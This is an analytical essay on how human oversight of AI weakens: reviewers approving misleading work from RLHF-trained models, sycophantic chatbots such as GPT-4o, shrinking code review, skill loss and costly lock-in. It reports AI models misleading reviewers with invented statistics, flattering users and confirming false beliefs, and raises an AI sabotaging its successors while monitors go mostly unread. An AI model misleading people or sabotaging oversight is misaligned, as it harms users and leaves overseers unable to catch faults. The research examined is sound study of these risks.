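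Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Probes had been almost perfect at detecting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but the probe did little better than guessing on the models in their study. A developer who tested a detector only on deliberate sabotage would therefore trust it too much.

Academic reviewers may be losing a similar clue. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) argues that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which worked when writing well took effort, but that they should now mostly disregard the prose. This is an opinion, but a case in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) fits it. Researchers gave a language model a set of papers to review, and the result seemed competent at first, but it had left out eleven of the papers.

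Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how often people approve bad work in general. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than most people can read in three minutes, so reviewers had to spot-check. Reviewers in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues deliberately based the programming reward on similarly limited testing. A company with a thorough test suite would have caught many of the errors. The models, with about 7 billion parameters each, are also very small by the standards of 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, but reviewers might catch a larger or smaller share of those that remained.

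### Users who like the answer

Outside the laboratory, the reviewer is often the user, who has no answer key and may want a particular answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgement in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. In some of the worst conversations, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were watching them, and Claude treated technical glitches as proof.

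Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-step scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one step of a human's, which is a loose standard on so short a scale.

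Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any kind received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Where the conversation showed that harm had actually occurred, the ratings depended on whether users recognised it. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted gave ratings well below average, while users who had adopted a false belief gave ratings above average.

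These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. An experiment can make that comparison by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a critical AI. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,405 participants.

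In a comparison of advice from 11 language models and from people, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. The models were also tested on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. When the community had ruled against the poster, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one person who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

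In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who spoke to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who spoke to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also rated the flattering version 9 per cent higher for quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. They described both versions as objective and fair about equally often, so they did not recognise the flattery.

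The comparison overstates the effect of flattery alone. Cheng and colleagues told the critical version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiments compared praise with reproach, and a balanced adviser might have scored as well as the flatterer. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts either. The experiments do show that people can give higher ratings to an adviser that makes them less willing to reconsider, even after a single conversation.

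Whether such ratings corrupt a model depends on how developers use them. Sharma and colleagues ran a rough counterpart to Wen and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking for a moral verdict, and generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's choices, to pick the best answer. The share of disempowering picks stayed about the same as the number of answers to choose from grew, whereas it would have risen if the preference model had favoured agreement as users do. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it neither encouraged the behaviour much nor discouraged it. Wen and colleagues found a larger effect, but they retrained the model, which is a stronger test than picking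 among finished answers.

### Misjudging one's own speed

People can misjudge an AI system's help even when nobody has trained it to please them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced programmers working on their own mature open-source projects (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that they believed the tools had sped them up. They made this mistake about speed, which is easier to check than the quality of advice because anyone can time a task.

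The slowdown finding is probably out of date. In February 2026 METR (2026) reported on a second trial, in which programmers from the original group took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both uncertainty ranges include no effect, running from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the original group, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the recruits. METR thinks that AI probably did speed programmers up by late 2025, but it could not determine by how much, partly because some refused to work without AI and others held back tasks that they expected it to speed up. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

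The later trial weakens the case that AI tools slow experts down, but it gives no reason to trust experts' impressions of the tools. METR still warns that programmers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable.

### What merge and revert rates can miss

A company could measure what happens to the work instead of relying on impressions. In software, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request, a colleague normally reviews it, and the company merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert (undo) it, so a low revert rate looks like evidence of good work.

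*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached the target after ten months, and by then AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

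Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from roughly 11 to about 99.

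Yet the usual indicators hardly moved. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests. In the two weeks after developers merged a change written by AI, they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop. If AI had been adding a lot of code that failed immediately, reverts would almost certainly have risen.

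A high merge rate is weak evidence of good work, because a company that reviews less strictly will merge more of whatever it receives. The revert rate is the share of changes that are defective multiplied by the chance that someone notices a defect and undoes the change, so it can stay the same while more defects remain. If 4 per cent of changes are defective and people revert half of those, the revert rate is 2 per cent. If the defective share doubles to 8 per cent and people revert only a quarter of them, the rate is still 2 per cent, but the defects left in the product have tripled from 2 to 6 per cent of all changes. Less thorough review could plausibly lower the chance of noticing a defect, since fewer people would know the code well enough to suspect one.

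He and colleagues have no data on defects or service failures. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This could mean that developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs, or that they were repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

Evidence from a larger group of companies is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual output had risen, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had risen several times faster. Faros AI sells tools for measuring engineering work, and its figures do not come from a controlled comparison, but they include incidents, which He and colleagues could not count.

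The same uncertainty affects estimates of how much AI speeds up research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. If code quality has fallen unnoticed, his estimate is too high. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

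The data from He and colleagues fit overload better than automation bias as an explanation for the thinner reviewing. When they compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, people left about 9 per cent more comments on those written by AI and took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. Complacent reviewers would have commented less and merged faster. But humans approved about half of all pull requests without any comment. Those reviewers may have read the code carefully and found nothing, clicked through in a hurry, or trusted the AI reviewer that had already passed it. Only the last is automation bias, and a count of approvals cannot separate the three.

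### Critique, debate and outcome checks

When people have too little time to review everything, AI can help them review it and can find real faults that human experts miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8 per cent were correct.

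AI reviewers also tend to find the same faults as each other. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9 per cent of cases, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers criticised 83.0 per cent of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the human panel's specific criticisms. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel therefore helps more than replacing the panel with AI reviewers, because humans are less likely to all overlook the same things.

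A correct criticism makes no difference if nobody acts on it. For its 2026 conference, AAAI, an association for AI research, added AI reviews to the human ones and surveyed authors and reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their evaluation or interpretation of a paper. Nearly half thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught. The 13.8 per cent figure may be low because people ignored good criticism, or because their evaluations were already sound. We cannot tell which from a survey, because respondents are describing their own judgement. To show that AI critique improves judgement, researchers would need to compare decisions made with and without it against known right answers.

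In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. This addresses a weakness in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where reviewers heard an argument for only one side. An opponent could have pointed out that the argument's statistics were invented. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisted review had not tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors like those RLHF produced in their models. It is reasonable to hope that debate and critique help people catch such errors, but there is little evidence yet that they do.

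The evidence for checking outcomes is stronger. Wen and colleagues repeated their training but rewarded correct answers instead of answers that people would approve. The models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled reviewers far less often. This also counts against the idea that RLHF inevitably makes models misleading, since the reward caused the problem. Checking outcomes works only where developers can afford to find out which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues chose their two tasks because an answer key already existed.

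### Errors that surface and errors that may not

If reviewers too readily approve code that crashes, the company pays for some failures and repairs, but it seldom takes long to find the faults. A user sees the failure, a log records when it began, and an engineer can usually trace it to a particular change and revert it. The main exceptions are faults that appear only under rare conditions. For example, a security hole can sit in working code for years until an attacker finds it.

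People notice an omission only if they know what should have been there. The researchers had assigned the papers for their AI-written literature review themselves, so they could tell that eleven were missing. A reader with only the finished text would have found nothing wrong with it.

Poor personal advice may never be recognised as poor. Someone whom an AI has persuaded not to apologise may lose a friend and blame the friend, with no error message to show that the advice was bad. Sharma and colleagues found cases of users acting on false beliefs. Some of these users ended relationships or lost money, and most went on believing. Reviewing single conversations more carefully would not help much, because neither the user nor an outside reviewer can see what would have happened without the advice.

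Comparing groups can still reveal such harm. A company could randomly assign users to one of two versions of its AI and ask them some months later about their friendships, debts or health. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also compared groups, but they measured intentions immediately after the conversation. A longer study would cost more, and researchers would have to follow people after they stopped using the product and decide in advance which harms to ask about.

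## How dependence removes the means to do without a system

People may keep a system they know causes harm because nobody can do its work any more or because its users refuse to give it up. The skill, staff and will needed to do without it can disappear at very different speeds, and some are much easier to rebuild than others.

### Taking over when out of practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators of automated industrial plants can lose the skills they need to take over. Their job is to watch the plant and, if the automation fails, to call someone more experienced or take over themselves. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical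 skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the plant like a beginner.

Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that people usually have to step in when something is already wrong, which is when they need the most skill. They may have little warning, and they need time to switch from monitoring to controlling and to find out what has been happening.

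The operators of a compliant AI system can at least choose when to take over its work. A hospital that finds a fault in its scheduling software could pick a quiet week, run the old method alongside the software, and gradually return the work to staff. Managers can't do this if the fault is too harmful to keep the software running while staff relearn the job.

### Experienced doctors without their software

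The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021. The software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

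The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unassisted procedures before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points overall (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. One sign of this is that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of procedures, below the original 28.4 per cent. If the software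 helps, the rate should have risen unless the patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had become considerably worse.

Even if the doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. They did nearly half of their procedures without AI in the second period, and three months is short compared with their careers, which averaged 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it. Romańczyk told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he also suspected overreliance (Rogelberg, 2025). If they are right, the decline should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill would be.

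*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. That final rate was not clearly different from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between individual doctors.

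The doctors therefore showed no clear lasting improvement or loss from using the software. The trial could still have missed a modest loss, since its uncertainty range for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points. Doctors also tend to improve with time, which could have masked some loss among the less experienced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because it appeared while doctors were still using AI on other days. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation. On this evidence, a hospital could probably switch such software off without lasting damage, although its doctors might miss more growths at first.

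### Skills that people never learn

A beginner who has always worked with AI may never have had the skills that an out-of-practice expert could recover. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

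The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17 per cent, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. If AI had no effect, a gap this large would arise in about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone in that group finished the second task, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

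The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check AI-written code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors while working and had to solve them on their own. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
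|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

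The programmers who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed over all the work, and scored 26 percentage points higher. If this pattern holds, a company could avoid much of the loss with little extra time. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it cannot show how long the gap would last. Anyone in the AI group could probably have caught up on two short exercises in an afternoon. It would be more serious if programmers worked this way for years, but nobody has run a trial that long.

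*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) provides some evidence over a longer period, from a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a tutor based on GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent, but they later scored 17 per cent lower than students without AI on an exam that everyone took unaided. AI can evidently build a skill if the learner still does the work. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of about 84 per cent of the original group.

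### When the staff and the schools are gone

An organisation can lose its ability to work without AI even if its staff keep their skills, because it may employ too few people. In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. A health service might reasonably respond by employing fewer readers. If it cut their number by 44 per cent and later had to withdraw the software, it would need 79 per cent more readers than it had left. Unread scans could pile up even if the remaining readers were as skilled as before.

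A hospital could hire new readers quickly if other hospitals had trained people to spare. The problem is much harder when a whole profession has shrunk. Suppose that a country has 300 specialists who each work for 30 years, that ten retire and ten newly trained people join every year, and that training takes ten years. AI takes over the work and the schools close. After 15 years, 150 specialists remain, and the country discovers that the AI is doing harm. It reopens the schools at once, but the first students graduate ten years later, when only 50 specialists are left. With ten graduates a year, the profession needs another 30 years to return to 300, so recovery takes 40 years from the day the schools reopen.

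The country could shorten the time this takes by training more people at once, but the number of teachers limits how many it can train, and teachers come from the same shrinking group. It could also simplify the work, or recruit abroad if other countries had kept their schools open. Clarke expects the schools to close if AI systems replace most doctors and lawyers, because closing them would save money, but he offers no evidence that this has begun.

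Clarke's historical precedent is the spread of farming, which arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. After several generations, farming communities would have lost some of the skills needed to hunt and gather. Their populations had also grown too large to survive that way, so relearning the skills would not have been enough. Researchers dispute some of the evidence about early farmers' health, but this doesn't affect the point about population size. A software company whose output has tripled with AI faces a milder version of the same problem. Its engineers may remember how to write and review code by hand, but its customers now expect three times as much as the engineers could produce that way.

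### Attachment to a model

People may also be able to replace a system but not want to. OpenAI discovered this with GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT. After an update on 25 April 2025, the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. People complained, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. Correction worked well at that point, and the model did nothing to prevent it.

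According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update passed its checks because automated tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead. OpenAI had also begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs up, and believed this had weakened the training that kept flattery in check. In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that people in the trial had been more likely to come back to the new version every day. They also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned colleagues that it was too eager to please.

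The earlier version of GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older models without notice. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore it for paying users, and it was back within days. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a second removal with two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February as planned.

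Users' protests delayed the removal by six months, although they had a newer model that could do the same tasks. OpenAI had already restored a version without the April update, so users were not defending the version that had done the most obvious harm. But Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who enjoy being flattered are bad at judging how it affects them, and a company trying to withdraw a more harmful model could have met the same protests.

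Attachment seems to weaken once people have an alternative and time to get used to it. By the second removal, all but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users had moved to newer models. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, those who had not moved may still have been a large number of people, and they may have been the most attached.

Ordinary habit can also make people unwilling to work without AI. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, 25 per cent did. Participants were paid by the task and had good reason to hurry, so they may have used AI more for convenience than out of attachment to it. METR found similar reluctance among the programmers in its second trial.

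### Developers who depend on their own models

Usually only a model's developer can retrain it to fix a fault, and developers now use AI for much of their own work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. The share was above 90 per cent by November, according to company figures collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Claude also "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it.

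Anthropic produced these figures about itself and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. AI companies also choose what to publish and how to measure it, which makes their figures hard to compare. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure whether the staff could still write it themselves.

The volume of work is a better reason to doubt that people could manage without AI. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. If AI and human workdays were equally productive, people working without AI could do only about 15 per cent of the present work. The true figure is probably higher, since agents can spend many hours on failed attempts, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

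AI also does most of the checking. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from this that people read at most about one record in a million. People are therefore unlikely to come across by chance a fault that the monitors miss, though the low rate is less worrying because most records are presumably routine and the monitors are meant to select the worst.

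People still set the general direction of research and decide whether to train or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that companies will hand these decisions to an AI system that sabotages its successors. A compliant system would not do that, but its developers could still lose the understanding they need to correct it. Suppose Claude regularly makes a subtle mistake in the code that tests new models. It would accept retraining, but its developers would first have to find the mistake, and then repair the tests by hand, rely on Claude to repair them, or use an older model that doesn't make the same mistake.

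In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after someone had seen the problem, when people had to understand it and act.

### Why electricity and calculators are a poor comparison

Critics can reply that modern societies already depend on many things and are better off for it. Almost nobody could live for long without electricity, and most adults rely on calculators for long division. If dependence alone were dangerous, people should have given up both.

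Dependence does no harm as long as the system works and people can repair it. Clarke doubts that people would give up electricity even if it proved harmful, and argues that giving it up would destabilise society even if society did not collapse, making conflict more likely and leaving people less able to deal with other dangers. Keeping a harmful technology could therefore be the better choice for some time. People might keep it even after it stopped being the better choice, because each country would lose by giving it up first.

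Electricity and calculators have remained safe to depend on largely because their faults are easy to see and repair. When a power station fails, the lights go out and engineers know where to look. Anyone who doubts a calculator can try another one or work out a rough answer on paper, since children still learn enough arithmetic to do so. Poor advice from an AI system often has no obvious fault, and someone who has always relied on the system has nothing to compare the advice with.

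In most ordinary cases, people can deal with a faulty AI model without giving up AI altogether. If the model is compliant, its developers can retrain it or replace it with a better one. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with other models, nobody had to go back to working without AI. But this approach requires people who can tell that the replacement is better. If they have lost that expertise, or if every available model has the same fault because developers trained them all in the same way, replacing one model with another leaves the harm in place.

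Clarke adds that farming and industry still needed people at most stages of production. In the future he describes, AI runs most of the economy, which would leave far fewer people with the skills to repair it. It is uncertain whether AI will reach that point, but until it does, companies and governments can still choose which skills to keep.

### Practising without the system

Airlines have faced this choice for decades. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings. The accident closely matches Bainbridge's description, because a confusing fault suddenly handed control to pilots who had not practised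 for it.

Regular practice can prevent some of this, but it has to cover the right skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they had. The pilots could control the aircraft and read its instruments well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who only flew by hand in good weather would be practising the skill they were least likely to lose. The study was small and did not test whether more practice would have helped, but it suggests that training should concentrate on diagnosis and decisions.

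Written fallback procedures also need practice. Hospitals usually have a way of working on paper when their electronic records fail. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 reports of safety problems during such failures. Staff had no fallback procedure or did not follow it in 35 of them, and carried one out successfully in only 21. Staff file these reports when something goes wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often fallbacks fail. They still show that having a procedure doesn't mean people can use it.

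A surprise test would reveal more than a written plan. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies plant known flaws in their agents' work and count how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security already tests its screeners this way by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray displays. Apollo Research has similarly tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results would probably be too favourable.

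Organisations could test their dependence on a system by switching it off on randomly chosen days and measuring how well people work without it. The Polish centres did this as part of a trial of the software, which revealed that unassisted detection had fallen. If the software had run every day, nobody would have noticed the fall, because the centres would have had no recent unassisted results to compare with the old ones.

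## When replacing a system costs more than its harm

People may keep a system they know is causing harm, even when they could do the work another way, because removing it is too expensive. An operator that cares only about cost adds up the future harm that replacement would avoid, discounts the later years because money now is worth more than money later, and replaces the system only if the total exceeds the switching cost.

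Suppose a water company's scheduling system sends repair crews to the wrong leaks and wastes 10 million a year. (All numbers in this example are invented.) At a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing 10 million a year indefinitely has a present value of 10 / 0.05 = 200 million. If the company spotted the fault at launch, it could replace the system for 20 million and gain 180 million overall. But the replacement cost grows by 30 per cent a year as the company builds more on the system. After *t* years it is 20 × 1.3^*t* million, which exceeds the 200 million loss after about 8.8 years.

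Replacing the system costs 97 million if the company notices the waste after six years, which is still worthwhile, but 276 million if it takes ten. In the second case, the company keeps the system and continues to lose 10 million a year. Detection can take that long. Faults in the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system took about two decades to reach a court judgment.

By year ten, keeping the system is cheaper than replacing it, even when the company counts all of the harm, so a company that keeps it is not miscalculating. This is lock-in, because the company would have chosen another system at the start if it had known how this would turn out.

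The time available for replacement depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Value of the harm avoided (millions) | Replacement stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | After 8.8 years |
| Switching cost grows by 15% a year | 200 | After 16.5 years |
| Discount rate of 2% | 500 | After 12.3 years |
| Discount rate of 10% | 100 | After 6.1 years |
| Managers count only the next three years of harm | 27 | After 1.2 years |
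| Nine-tenths of the harm falls on others, and the company ignores it | 20 | At launch |

Assuming steady growth of 30 per cent a year probably overstates the switching cost in later years, because a company eventually runs out of things to connect to a system. If the cost levelled off at 150 million, replacing the system would be worthwhile however late the company noticed the harm.

The switching cost matters only when the developer cannot or will not remove the fault by retraining the model. Retraining usually costs much less than switching, because the software around the model stays in place.

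### Growing harm and falling costs

Harm can grow too, for instance as more people use the system. Suppose the water company's waste grows by 40 per cent a year, and each year the company assumes the waste will stay at its current level. The harm avoided is then worth 200 × 1.4^*t* million, against a switching cost of 20 × 1.3^*t* million. The harm avoided starts at ten times the switching cost and the ratio rises every year, so replacement is always worthwhile. A company that foresaw the growth would have even more reason to act. If the waste grew by only 10 per cent a year, more slowly than the switching cost, replacement would stop being worthwhile after 13.8 years, compared with 8.8 years if the waste stayed constant.

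Steady harms are therefore the most likely to continue after they are discovered. A harm that grows quickly will eventually justify almost any switching cost, as long as someone notices it and has to pay for it.

A falling switching cost can also prolong harm. Suppose that replacement costs 150 million and becomes 20 per cent cheaper each year as better products arrive. Under the simple rule, the company should replace the system now, since 150 million is less than 200 million. But waiting a year costs the company 10 million in waste and takes 30 million off the price. The company does better by waiting until the price falls below about 40 million, which takes six years. By then the system, which was worth replacing from the start, has done 60 million of harm. Buyers of AI may often face this choice, because new models arrive every few months and are often cheaper for the same quality.

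### Why the switching cost grows

Much of the cost of replacing an AI model comes from what people have built around it, and each new workflow adds to that cost. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supplies armed forces with intelligence analysis and helps them choose targets, ran partly on Claude. According to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), people had built many of its prompts and workflows with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to install another model and rebuild parts of its software. Military developers expected to lose the agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

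Prompts and data formats also make a system more expensive to replace. A prompt refined on one model may work less well on another, and someone has to convert any records that only the old system can read. Staff need retraining, which costs more if they have lost the skill to work without the system. A defence contractor told Military Times that career IT staff hated the order to remove Claude because they had finally got operators comfortable with AI. In regulated work, the replacement also needs approval. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that supplies the US government, estimated that certifying a new system for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

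A US official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) pays for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official said this was because the military's own AI platform cannot access an email inbox or be used to build agents. If so, a replacement that answers questions just as well would still be far less useful until someone connected it to the other systems people work with.

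Other people's choices can also raise the cost of replacing a system. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Suppose hospitals choose one after another, in random order, between two AI systems. Half prefer system A by 2 points, and half prefer system B by 2 points. Each existing customer makes a system worth 0.1 points more to the next hospital, because there are more trained staff to hire and more add-ons to buy. Once A is more than 20 customers ahead, even hospitals that would otherwise prefer B choose A, and the lead grows with every new customer.

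Arthur showed that in a market like this, chance eventually gives one technology an unbeatable lead. Nobody can predict which one, and it may not be the one that would have served people best in the long run. A hospital that later wants to switch from A to B finds few staff who know B and few products that work with it.

The result depends on returns that keep increasing. If customers stopped adding value after the fifteenth, A could gain at most 1.5 points from its popularity. Hospitals that prefer B by 2 points would still choose B, and both systems would survive.

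### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of such lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to the 1870s, when it helped keep the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak designed a rival layout in the 1930s, but almost nobody switched to it. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists' extra speed on Dvorak's keyboard covered the cost of retraining them within ten days of full-time work.

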